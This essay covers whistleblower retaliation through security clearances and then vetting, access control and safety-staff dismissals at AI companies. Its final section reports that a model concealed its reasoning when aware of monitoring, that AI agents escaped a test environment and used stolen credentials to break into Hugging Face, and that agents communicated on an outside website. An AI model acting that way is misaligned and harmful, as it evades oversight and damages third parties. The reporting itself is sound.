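Judges rarely ask why an agency revoked someone's clearance, and the employee usually can't find out how the agency treated colleagues who did the same thing. An inspector general can investigate both. Inspectors general belong to the executive branch, so they can read the security office's files and question the officials who signed the revocation. But they can only recommend that a clearance be restored, not restore it themselves.

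Employees have had a right to this kind of review only since 2012. Before then, people who lost a clearance for whistleblowing "had no real avenues for redress", the lawyer Sean Bigley wrote in ClearanceJobs' *DoD's Two-Track System for Resolving Whistleblower Reprisal and Why It Isn't Working* (2018). In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids officials to retaliate through clearances. *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012) attributed the order to Congress's continuing failure to extend the main whistleblower law to intelligence employees. Congress wrote the directive's provisions into law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). In 2022, the Director of National Intelligence issued Security Executive Agent Directive 9, which requires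 every agency to have an appeal process for whistleblowers (ClearanceJobs, *SEAD 9 Establishes Policy to Help Protect Whistleblower Security Clearances*).

### What each side has to show

Suppose a Navy sonar engineer tells an inspector general that the Navy misled Congress, and the Navy revokes her clearance four months later. Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives her 90 days to appeal within the agency. Former employees and contractors' staff have the same right.

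An employee has to show that she made a protected disclosure and that it was a "contributing factor" in the revocation, though not necessarily the main reason. Investigators can infer that it contributed if the official knew about her report and acted soon afterward, usually within about a year. In 2022 Congress also broadened what counts as a protected disclosure. Reports of ordinary mismanagement now qualify, where the directive requires gross mismanagement. So do reports that an employee makes in the normal course of her duties, which helps an engineer whose job is to test sonar.

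The agency then has to show that it would have done the same thing if she had kept quiet. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence of this for an ordinary punishment such as a demotion, but for a clearance decision it only has to show that this is more likely than not. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the Navy would have acted anyway, the Navy would probably lose if it had demoted her but win if it had revoked her clearance. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic therefore has an easier defense if he acts against her clearance.

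Reviewers must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the threat to national security, but that deference doesn't have to decide the case. For example, a reviewer can defer to the Navy on how dangerous a foreign contact is and still question whether the contact exists.

### Why the agency head still decides

The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report to the agency head. Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (White House, 2012), requires agency heads to "carefully consider" the inspector general's recommendations. The statute is firmer, but it leaves the finding of retaliation to the agency itself. An agency that finds retaliation "shall" return the employee, as nearly as is practicable and reasonable, to the position she would otherwise have held, and the remedy can include back pay and up to $300,000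 in damages.

The reason for this is that an accusation made in retaliation can still be true. Suppose a manager who is furious about the sonar report tells the security office that the engineer has hidden a large debt to a foreign businessman. The manager has retaliated, but if the debt is real, someone still has to decide whether the engineer can be trusted with secrets. Since *Egan*, courts have treated that decision as a prediction for the executive branch to make. But the official who makes it also has the last word when there is no debt, and that official may run the agency the engineer embarrassed.

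Someone who alleges retaliation can ask for a review by three inspectors general. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *External Review Panel Procedures* give the applicant 60 days to apply after the agency's decision. That inspector general first decides whether to convene a panel, looking for signs of a serious error, new evidence or basic unfairness. A computer picks the other two members at random, and nobody may review a decision by their own agency. These are sensible protections against a panel that favors the agency. But the panel upholds the original decision unless it finds one of those problems, and even then it can only make recommendations. The agency head has 90 days to report any action taken on them. If the agency head doesn't respond, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the president.

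The statute also lets her appeal to the director, whose principal deputy normally chairs the panel that hears such cases. That appeal would be little help to someone whose clearance the director had revoked, as happened to Harry Hannah and 36 others in August 2025.

All this takes time, especially if the Navy has only suspended her clearance. She can't appeal a suspension during an investigation until it has lasted a year, or longer if the agency head certifies that ending it would risk imminent harm to national security. The table assumes that she files each complaint immediately and that every office takes the full time it is normally allowed.

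| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Suspension before she can complain | 365 |
| Inspector general's investigation | 180 |
| Inspector general hands over the file | 30 |
| Decision on whether to convene a panel | 90 |
| Notice of that decision | 14 |
| Panel's review | 270 |
| Agency head's reply | 90 |
| Total | 1,039 |

That is about two years and ten months, without counting extensions or the time the agency takes over its own decision.

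An employee can't take a retaliatory clearance action to court instead of to an inspector general. The Supreme Court's decision in *Egan* left Congress free to allow such lawsuits, but when Congress banned retaliation through clearances in 2014, it wrote that nothing in that section of the law permits or requires judicial review.

### The Secret Service agent

In 2017, for the first time under the directive, the DHS Office of Inspector General upheld an agent's complaint of retaliation through his security clearance. The published report leaves out his name, but Bigley, who represented him, has identified him as Robert MacQueen.

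MacQueen was a senior special agent in the Secret Service's Minneapolis office who filed eleven discrimination complaints between 2009 and 2014. He also objected several times to his superiors that investigators had seized $26 million from Inter-Mark, a company suspected of running a Ponzi scheme, without identifying any victims. The head of the office worried that these objections would damage relations with federal prosecutors. In October 2011 he went to see the prosecutors and asked them to take some action against MacQueen, but they called it an internal Secret Service matter.

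In April 2010 police stopped MacQueen for speeding in a government car with his daughter in it. He reported the stop himself, and his boss at the time took the car away for 30 days. In September 2012 a routine reinvestigation turned up police records of the stop, and a deputy assistant director sent the matter to internal affairs. The investigators went on to examine MacQueen's use of a government gas card and his attendance.

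On May 16, 2013, the head of the Minneapolis office told the chief of the security clearance division that MacQueen wasn't fit for duty. The chief suspended his clearance the same day on psychological grounds. Nine months later she revoked it in a 20-page notice that cited his finances, personal conduct and criminal conduct but didn't mention his mental health. MacQueen had no chance to answer these allegations before the revocation.

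The inspector general concluded that the Secret Service's psychological grounds for suspending MacQueen were a pretext. The inspector general found six comparable cases of agents suspended on psychological grounds. The Secret Service had sent all six for a medical examination, but it never sent MacQueen. The lawyer who oversaw clearance cases said she had thought "he'd be found fit for duty". The head of the Minneapolis office told investigators in 2016 that he had feared MacQueen might "snap", but three months before the suspension he had written in an email that nobody in the office had seen signs of danger. MacQueen's direct supervisor remembered being more concerned about another discrimination complaint.

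Less evidence supports the finding on the revocation. Two security experts at DHS headquarters thought that much of the alleged conduct belonged in disciplinary proceedings and that the evidence about the gas card seemed insufficient. But the inspector general compared MacQueen with only three agents, all of whom the Secret Service had first suspended on psychological grounds. It would have been more useful to compare MacQueen with agents who had misused government cars, since such misuse was one of the main charges.

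The security chief may not have known about MacQueen's objections to the seizure, but the inspector general attributed the Minneapolis boss's knowledge to her because the boss had controlled the information she received. Under this reasoning, a manager can't escape responsibility by passing a critic's case to an honest official, provided that investigators trace the case back to the manager. This matters for cases like Thomas Drake's, which failed because the officials who acted against him hadn't known that he had helped with an audit.

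### How much of the complaint succeeded

The inspector general upheld two of the five acts of retaliation MacQueen had alleged: the suspension and the revocation, together with the paid leave and then unpaid suspension that followed from them. Bigley exaggerated in ClearanceJobs by calling the report "completely vindicating".

The other three were the referral to internal affairs, a delayed promotion and a restriction on MacQueen's access to files. The deputy assistant director was responsible for the first two, and investigators found no evidence that he had known about the complaints. They accepted that the file restriction was meant to preserve evidence, since MacQueen could still read the files under supervision. They found that one of MacQueen's three kinds of disclosure wasn't protected. He had alleged that the Secret Service denied counseling to a colleague who later killed himself,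 but he had no direct knowledge of this, and the colleague had declined an offer of counseling.

The inspector general also did not decide whether the government had been wrong to seize Inter-Mark's money, since MacQueen only needed a reasonable belief that it had. Still, he won on the two actions that had left him without work and pay. After he had gone more than three years without pay, the inspector general recommended that the Secret Service restore his clearance and give him back pay and attorney fees.

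### The Navy recommendation

The second case began at the Navy Cyberwarfare Development Group in Fort Meade, Maryland. An employee told a Navy official in a meeting that she had misrepresented a mission's readiness. He also complained twice that she had abused her discretion in how she treated him. The official recommended that the Pentagon revoke his eligibility for classified information. Its adjudicators did so, but restored it after reading his rebuttal.

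The Department of Defense Inspector General found in October 2024 that this was retaliation. The official's recommendation contained inaccuracies, and she had a motive to retaliate. But the employee's most serious allegation, about the mission's readiness, didn't count as a protected disclosure because he had no reasonable basis for it. He won because of his complaints about how she had treated him. Investigators didn't confirm any alleged wrongdoing beyond the employee's own treatment in either this case or MacQueen's, so an employee can win a retaliation case even if nobody fixes the problem he reported.

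The inspector general used the "clear and convincing" standard here. The Navy might have done better under the statute's easier standard, though the inaccuracies would have weakened its case under either.

The case also shows how much a rebuttal can matter. The adjudicators, who are supposed to protect employees from vindictive supervisors, first accepted an inaccurate recommendation and corrected the mistake only after hearing from the employee. MacQueen got a chance to respond only after the Secret Service had revoked his clearance.

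Because the employee had his access back, the inspector general recommended no remedy for him. It recommended that the Navy secretary consider disciplining the official, who had retired.

### Complaints that failed

Between 2018 and 2023, the Justice Department's inspector general closed four complaints from FBI employees about retaliatory clearance decisions, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024). None led to corrective action. In three, the inspector general found that the FBI would have acted against the employee anyway. The employees' violations included unauthorized access to an FBI database, theft, and giving classified information to someone outside the bureau.

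These are much more serious than a stray thumb drive, and the bureau would plausibly have revoked the clearance of an employee who stole but had never complained. However, GAO didn't reexamine the merits of the complaints, so this is the inspector general's assessment, not an independent one.

The fourth complaint failed because it wasn't about a clearance or access decision. Another employee tried to complain about a suspension that had lasted less than a year, but the inspector general had no power to take the case. The FBI restored the clearance before the year was up, so the inspector general couldn't find out whether the suspension was retaliation.

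The one-year rule gives an agency that has just learned of a possible leak time to investigate before it has to defend itself. But an FBI employee loses pay as soon as the suspension begins, so a manager could leave someone unpaid for eleven months and never have to justify it to an inspector general. Letting inspectors general privately examine suspensions after, say, 90 days would give the employee some protection without exposing the agency's evidence.

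### What the Justice Department left out

For years the Justice Department didn't give employees even the appeal that the statute allowed after a year's suspension. Horowitz reported in May 2024 that the department's 2018 instructions let employees claim retaliation only after a final decision to revoke their clearance, which could take several years. In one case the FBI suspended an employee's clearance for about 15 months before revoking it, then took four more months to give him the information behind the decision. He asked the bureau to reconsider, and more than two years after his pay stopped he was still waiting for an answer. Under the department's rules he still couldn't have filed a retaliation complaint, but Horowitz's office had opened an investigation under the statute.

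Under the statute, employees who allege retaliation should also keep their "government employment status" during the review, as far as practicable. The Drug Enforcement Administration pointed out that people on unpaid suspension are still government employees. Horowitz answered that this status becomes untenable if the suspension is long, and that agencies should at least look for work that doesn't require a clearance. The FBI said such work would be hard to find, and admitted that it had stopped sending the department the monthly updates required for suspensions longer than 90 days.

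GAO found more mistakes in the department's policy, which gave employees 30 days to appeal instead of the statute's 90 and required them to ask for reconsideration first. FBI officials told GAO that they had been following the policy, not the statute. In July 2024, the department revised the policy to fix both problems and added an appeal for long suspensions.

In November 2024 GAO reported that the policy still didn't require the department to take corrective action when the inspector general found retaliation. It provided only for written notice to the employee if the department restored the clearance or took other action. Officials told GAO that the policy implied they would follow the inspector general's recommendations, but they didn't point to where it did. GAO accepted that national security might sometimes prevent the department from restoring a clearance, but objected that the policy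 didn't require action even when there was no such threat. It also found that the FBI's mandatory whistleblower training didn't mention that employees could take clearance complaints to the inspector general. The department agreed to fix both problems.

### What a low success rate means

Few of the available figures are about clearances. The last two rows of the table show how many cases were closed by the Justice Department offices that rule on FBI complaints about other kinds of retaliation, such as demotion.

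| Complaints | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, clearance abuse, fifteen years to 2006 | 19 | None substantiated |
| FBI, clearance retaliation, closed 2018–2023 | 4 | No corrective action |
| FBI, other retaliation, closed 2009–2013 | 16 | 3 orders for corrective action, no settlements |
| FBI, other retaliation, closed 2018–2022 | 50 | 4 orders for corrective action, 8 settlements |

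The FBI's four clearance complaints are too few to reveal much. If a quarter of complaints were valid and investigators caught every valid one, four complaints would still produce no findings about 32% of the time (0.75^4). On the same assumptions, the Pentagon's 19 complaints would produce no findings only about 0.4% of the time, so either far fewer than a quarter of them were valid or investigators missed some.

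We can't tell from the success rate alone whether few complaints are valid or investigators miss many valid ones. Suppose employees file 100 complaints. The success rate is 10% if ten are valid and investigators catch them all, but also if 40 are valid and investigators catch a quarter of them. Outsiders could test this better by reinvestigating a random sample of the rejected complaints. External review panels don't provide such a test because they see only cases that employees have kept fighting.

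There is evidence for both explanations. Three of the four FBI employees had committed serious violations. Investigators closed an estimated 28% of the FBI's other retaliation complaints because the disclosure didn't concern the kind of wrongdoing that the rules cover. But they closed an estimated 26% at least partly because the inspector general's office declined to investigate, sent the complaint to the FBI's own inspectors, or both. Those complaints may have been weak, but the office receives about 14,000 complaints of all kinds a year, so its decision not to investigate one is little evidence that the complaint was weak.

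In MacQueen's case, an investigation found support for a claim that a judge had dismissed. In 2012 he took his claim about Inter-Mark to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body that had heard Egan's appeal. An administrative judge dismissed it, reasoning that a federal judge had approved the seizure, so nobody could reasonably think that prosecutors had done wrong. The DHS investigators later interviewed another agent who knew the case. He criticized MacQueen's work, but he also said that the government had "jumped the gun". That interview turned a claim that had looked frivolous into a protected disclosure. The investigation took about two and a half years. The U.S. Attorney's Office refused to cooperate, and a retired inspector agreed only to a short telephone interview.

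Other complaints never reach an inspector general. From 2018 to 2022 the FBI revoked 243 clearances, but GAO counted only four clearance complaints. Most of the people who lost clearances probably had no retaliation to report. But one employee took a clearance complaint to a Justice Department office that had no power to hear it, and the FBI gave another the wrong deadline. Employees may also be afraid to file. At OPM, the government's human resources agency, they can't file anonymously because the inspector general has to tell the security office, which can decide on the clearance before the inspector general has finished. Settlements lower the success rate too, since an agency has most reason to settle the complaints it expects to lose.

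The legal test is whether the agency would have taken the same action without the disclosure, and this may be part of the problem. Once a full search has turned up a breach, the agency can often truthfully say that it revokes clearances for such breaches. An investigator should also ask whether the agency would have searched at all without the disclosure. The DHS inspector general asked this in MacQueen's case and treated the referral to internal affairs as a possible separate act of retaliation. MacQueen lost on that point because the official who made the referral apparently didn't know he was a critic.

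## Vetting and access control at AI companies

Most people who build advanced AI models work for private companies, which decide whom to trust with their secrets. Some of those secrets are valuable enough for a foreign government to steal. The companies have also made safety commitments, which are public or contractual promises about how they will test, monitor, secure or withhold their models. Access controls that stop a thief can also stop an employee from showing that the company has broken one of these promises.

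### What the companies protect

The most obvious target for thieves is a model's weights, the numbers a company produces by training the model on huge amounts of data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimates that Google spent nearly $200 million training Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model might cost less than a cent per thousand words. A thief could also use the model without the company's restrictions or monitoring.

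Training methods are valuable too. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Methods are harder to guard than weights because a researcher can explain a good training method in a short conversation, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can stay in a data center.

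AI models have also begun to produce findings that are dangerous in themselves. In December 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the NSA, where Russell Tice and Thomas Drake had worked, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency had also asked them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had told the government that, with enough computing power, they could plausibly break the encryption that protects the internet, though they hadn't done so. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

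In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to their findings and were limiting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but they didn't announce a pause in their own research. Two days later, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, quoted unnamed sources who said both companies and Google had paused such research at the NSA's request.

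### The recorder in the conference room

A company's own employees can be a security risk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the Justice Department's account of one case. Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed an engineer on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to use. On October 5 he allegedly went in and seemed to look behind the television. The same day he left a bag in another room, and OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar device.

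Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 over a recording device hidden in a meeting room. Officials say he was trying to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had reported the device to the FBI and dismissed him (Lacsina, *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty.

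If the allegations are true, they are good evidence that AI companies need to protect themselves against their own staff, but weaker evidence for any particular control. Cameras, a limit on who could enter the room and a search of an unattended bag seem to have helped most, and none of these would hinder an employee who wanted to report a broken promise. Computer records may have helped too, since prosecutors say the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars.

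### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, then lists the measures that would probably stop each kind. The 2026 report does the same for training methods. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table mainly shows the measures that affect staff.

| Level | Attacker | For weights (2024) | Added for training methods (2026) |
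|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Basic security training | Confidentiality agreements that cover methods |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Regular training and drills | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, protection for staff who report security concerns |
| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | An insider-threat program | Screening of new hires, behavior monitoring, spot checks |
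| 4 | A state-backed group with up to $10 million | Integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors | Surveillance of messages, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence | Government-cleared staff, no remote work, possibly living on site |

An insider-threat program monitors and investigates employees who might steal, leak or sabotage. RAND's security levels for AI companies first include such a program at level 3. A company at level 2 therefore isn't really trying to stop its own staff from doing these things, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. In 2024, RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the government.

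Both reports describe what it would take to stop a given attacker and leave companies to decide whether the measures are worthwhile. Neither recommends the highest security level for every company. The security experts consulted for the reports mostly agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones, particularly about measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. For the 2026 report, RAND held a workshop with 20 participants. One was an expert in AI safety and one in AI research, while most of the others specialized in some kind of security. The group was well qualified to judge how to stop a spy, but less qualified to judge how the same measures would affect an employee with a complaint.

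In 2024, experts disagreed over how many people should be authorized to access model weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The number could also affect whether broken promises are reported. Suppose everyone who can see evidence of a broken promise has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 98% with 200 such people (1 − 0.98^200) and about 33% with 20.

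A company can restrict access to a model's weights without hiding the evidence critics need. Most staff can work with the model through software that doesn't let them copy it, and test results are in different files from the weights. A researcher who thinks the company skipped a promised test needs the test results, not the weights. Restrictions that protect training methods are more likely to obstruct her, because the methods are in the same documents, messages and conversations as the evidence.

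*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a group called the SL5 Task Force that is trying to turn level 5, the strictest level, into a standard companies can adopt. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, treats personnel as one of five areas of security but still lists how to vet them among its open questions.

### What companies have confirmed

Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that two people must authorize access to model weights, that it restricts which software can run on staff devices, and that it limits how much data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Google DeepMind cites RAND's security levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), but says it means their general principles, not RAND's list of concrete measures. Citing a RAND level this way doesn't commit a company to screening its staff or protecting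 those who report security concerns.

The public knows about OpenAI's cameras, room restrictions and bag searches mainly because of the criminal case. The joint statement confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic both limit access to their cryptography findings, a form of project-by-project access. An employee can't learn from any of this whether anyone reads her messages or what would make the security team investigate her.

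Actual practice may also be looser than the frameworks suggest. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. That would fail RAND's level 2, which requires companies to store weights only on servers. Such a company could become much safer without investigating anyone.

### Who gets hired, and whom they know

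Background checks are meant to stop a foreign intelligence service from placing someone in the company. The 2026 RAND report introduces them at level 3, for security staff and researchers who work closely with sensitive methods. A company could use them to reject an applicant who reported a previous employer, but not to obstruct a report about itself, because the applicant hasn't joined yet.

Checks that continue after hiring are a bigger problem for critics. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive methods must disclose every relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. The rule makes sense for an engineer whose brother works for a foreign ministry. But if the security team also treats a friendship with a journalist or an outside safety researcher as a conflict, then before an employee has complained about anything, the company already has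 a list of people she might turn to.

### Project-by-project access

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the central principle for protecting methods is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups of staff. They give the example of Dr. Chen, a data researcher at an invented company, who needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and a hacker who breaks into any of their accounts gets it. At level 2, Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary, so a hacker who breaks into her account finds only the summary.

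Suppose instead that Dr. Chen suspects the other team trained the model on data the company had promised not to use. The team leader who writes her summary is also the person who would have to admit this. Compartments are most likely to obstruct reports that depend on comparing what two teams know, such as a safety team's test results and a product team's release plans. At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments can't belong to any others, so perhaps only senior managers could make the comparison.

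A company could reduce this problem by giving a few safety reviewers access to every relevant compartment. Each reviewer would be another potential recruit for a spy, but the company could vet and watch a handful of people much more closely than a whole research staff. RAND already recommends independent assessments of each compartment's security at level 4, and a company could have someone check its safety commitments in the same way.

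### Monitoring of devices and messages

At level 3, software learns how each employee normally behaves and alerts the security team to anything unusual, such as someone suddenly opening many more files. This could catch an engineer who copies a project before leaving for a competitor, or a hacker using a stolen password. It could also flag a researcher who spends a weekend reading 50 test reports to check whether her company kept its word. Security officials suspended Richard Barlow partly because of how much he had read, and they misjudged his reasons for reading it.

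At level 4 the program can combine building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. Companies may also give each group of staff a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies the group it came from. These measures work against spies, but they make anonymous reporting very hard, because an employee who sends a regulator an exact copy of a document may reveal who she is.

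Companies can also demand to see personal devices. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI's security team suspected three safety researchers of leaking and asked them to unlock their own phones and show their Signal chats. OpenAI later dismissed the researchers, who deny breaking any rules. An employee who expects such a search might avoid consulting a lawyer by phone, even if she has leaked nothing.

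Monitoring can also help a critic. RAND suggests keeping important security logs on media that nobody can overwrite. If the company accused the researcher of opening forbidden files, these logs could show which files she had opened and whether colleagues who never complained had opened the same ones. But they would help her only if someone outside the company's management could read them.

### Limits on outside contacts

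The experts at RAND's workshop worried most about human intelligence gathering, particularly from employees who accidentally reveal too much at conferences or in casual conversation. Confidentiality agreements, travel approvals and reviews of papers and blog posts are meant to prevent this. The reviews also let a company read criticism before it is published. James Doyle's article on nuclear weapons passed such a review at Los Alamos, but officials later declared it classified.

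These limits could also make reports worse. Suppose our researcher isn't sure whether a shortened test was good enough. An outside expert could reassure her, so that she drops the matter, or confirm the problem and strengthen her case. Without outside advice, she has to rely on the colleagues who shortened the test or report a suspicion that might be mistaken. A company could name a few outside experts whom staff may consult in confidence, much as the government tells employees which officials can receive classified complaints.

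The protection that RAND adds at level 2 for people who report concerns covers only security concerns, including abuses by insiders. A company could provide it through a hotline for reporting careless colleagues and still not protect someone who thinks management skipped a safety test. Some reports would involve both security and safety, though. If a company has promised to secure its model weights but leaves copies on laptops, an employee who reports this is raising both a security problem and a broken safety commitment.

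### Badges and accounts

When people leave, the company cancels their badges and accounts, takes back their devices and asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted any company data. It has good reason to do this quickly, because RAND's experts judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees.

This control is the most final for a critic, because she can no longer look up the document that would prove her point, and keeping a copy would itself be a breach. Reports made after someone leaves therefore tend to rest on memory, and the company can dismiss them for that reason. A simple remedy would be to preserve the files connected with any open complaint, as the Secret Service did with Robert MacQueen's. That works best if the complaint comes before the dismissal, so a company can avoid it by dismissing the critic first.

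### How a company differs from an agency

A government agency that wants to revoke a clearance usually has to give a written explanation, wait for a reply and allow an appeal, but an AI company doesn't have to follow a similar process to dismiss someone. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, employment is normally at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without notice or a stated reason as long as it doesn't break a specific law or contract. An AI company also has no equivalent of the thirteen adjudicative guidelines, and it can largely decide for itself what counts as a breach of trust.

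The employee may also have far more money at stake. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that they earn, or "vest", over several years. If a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company dismisses her after 18 months, she loses the $2.5 million that hasn't vested. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because she already knows what she would lose. But she keeps the shares that have vested, and a competitor may hire her the following week, so she may be better able to afford a dispute than an unpaid FBI agent who needs permission to take another job.

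An employee who accuses her AI company of wrongdoing has no inspector general to complain to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got zero for the involvement of internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so some may have auditors they don't mention. But those auditors would work for the company she is accusing. Inspectors general work inside their agencies too, but the one at DHS was independent enough to uphold MacQueen's complaint.

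An AI company may have a financial reason to keep a critic quiet. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Whatever legal protection the researcher has, a court can examine her employer's motives, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan* concerns the government's control of its secrets, not a company's. In this respect she is better off than Barlow or Jason Lee.

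### Clearances for AI researchers

That advantage could disappear if AI staff needed government clearances. RAND's 2026 report puts this requirement at level 5, where only people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, could access certain methods. The NSA is considering more immediate rules. According to Geo News, its draft would require US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see any significant findings first. The government often demands clearances from companies that do secret work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

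The case for vetting and access control is stronger in cryptography than almost anywhere else in AI. Someone who learns how to break a common cipher could read other people's messages or steal their money, and replacing the cipher everywhere takes years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. A company can't search police and intelligence records the way a government can, so it would struggle to identify a trained spy.

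Critics of the plan doubt that it would work. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, argued that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The companies also employ many foreign researchers, some of whom might be barred from reading their own work if the government classified it.

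Reports about when to warn the public are most at risk. Suppose a company has promised to disclose serious weaknesses to the people they endanger, and a researcher finds one. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might prefer to keep the weakness secret for a while. If the researcher thought the delay was dangerous, she could no longer ask an uncleared colleague for advice, let alone tell the users. But the agency doesn't always choose secrecy. On December 2 it joined US technology companies in announcing that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than believed.

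A clearance requirement would also make losing access much worse. Today, a researcher fired by one company can try another. If the government revoked her clearance, she couldn't do the same work at any American company, just as Oppenheimer couldn't advise the other agencies that still wanted his help. Under *Egan*, she would have little chance of persuading a court to review the government's reasons.

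In return, if the government treated her like a defense contractor's employee, she could have a hearing before an administrative judge and take a retaliation claim to an inspector general. But Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the agency simply asks companies to keep certain people away from the work, those people could lose their access without getting any of the rights that come with a clearance.

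## OpenAI's dismissals of staff who had raised safety or security concerns

An AI company can cut off a critic without the government's help. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about weak security. Around October 1, 2026, it dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In both cases OpenAI cited how they had handled information, and they replied that it was punishing them for their work on safety or security. No judge or inspector general has published findings on either case, so the public must rely mostly on what each side chose to tell reporters.

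### The argument over readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer or act. People or other models can read this text and may catch a model planning to cheat on a test or break into a computer. A company loses some of that ability if it builds a model that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers, which nobody can easily read. It may do so anyway because such a model can perform better.

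The three researchers had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible and open to outside scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni's "cross-company work" concerned OpenAI's promises to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The dispute was therefore at least partly about a safety commitment.

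OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Six days later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that, by OpenAI's own admission, Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of monitoring. He asked about two design features, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". Broadly, a recurrent model passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can reason for longer without producing more text for people to read.

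Senator Blumenthal cited a public post by Korbak for his description of Astra. Korbak had therefore written about Astra under his own name while still at OpenAI, at least three weeks before the news of his dismissal. The post may only have explained OpenAI's own findings, but by September 9 Blumenthal was using it against the company.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of an embarrassing incident in July, when a swarm of the company's AI agents, models that can act on computers by themselves, escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of information for a task. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

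OpenAI announced in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that two outside groups would assess how the models had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak became METR's technical contact at OpenAI, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

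METR's summary of the work, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), lists three outsiders who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher under contract to METR. OpenAI had planned for only two days but invited the team back twice because of gaps in the data, according to a passage from METR's report that a reader quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

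OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They published 91 pages on August 26. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had been communicating for weeks. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had reportedly known about the site for months. Blumenthal asked whether the company had refused METR and Redwood any information. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Although OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation, it doesn't seem to have censored the findings.

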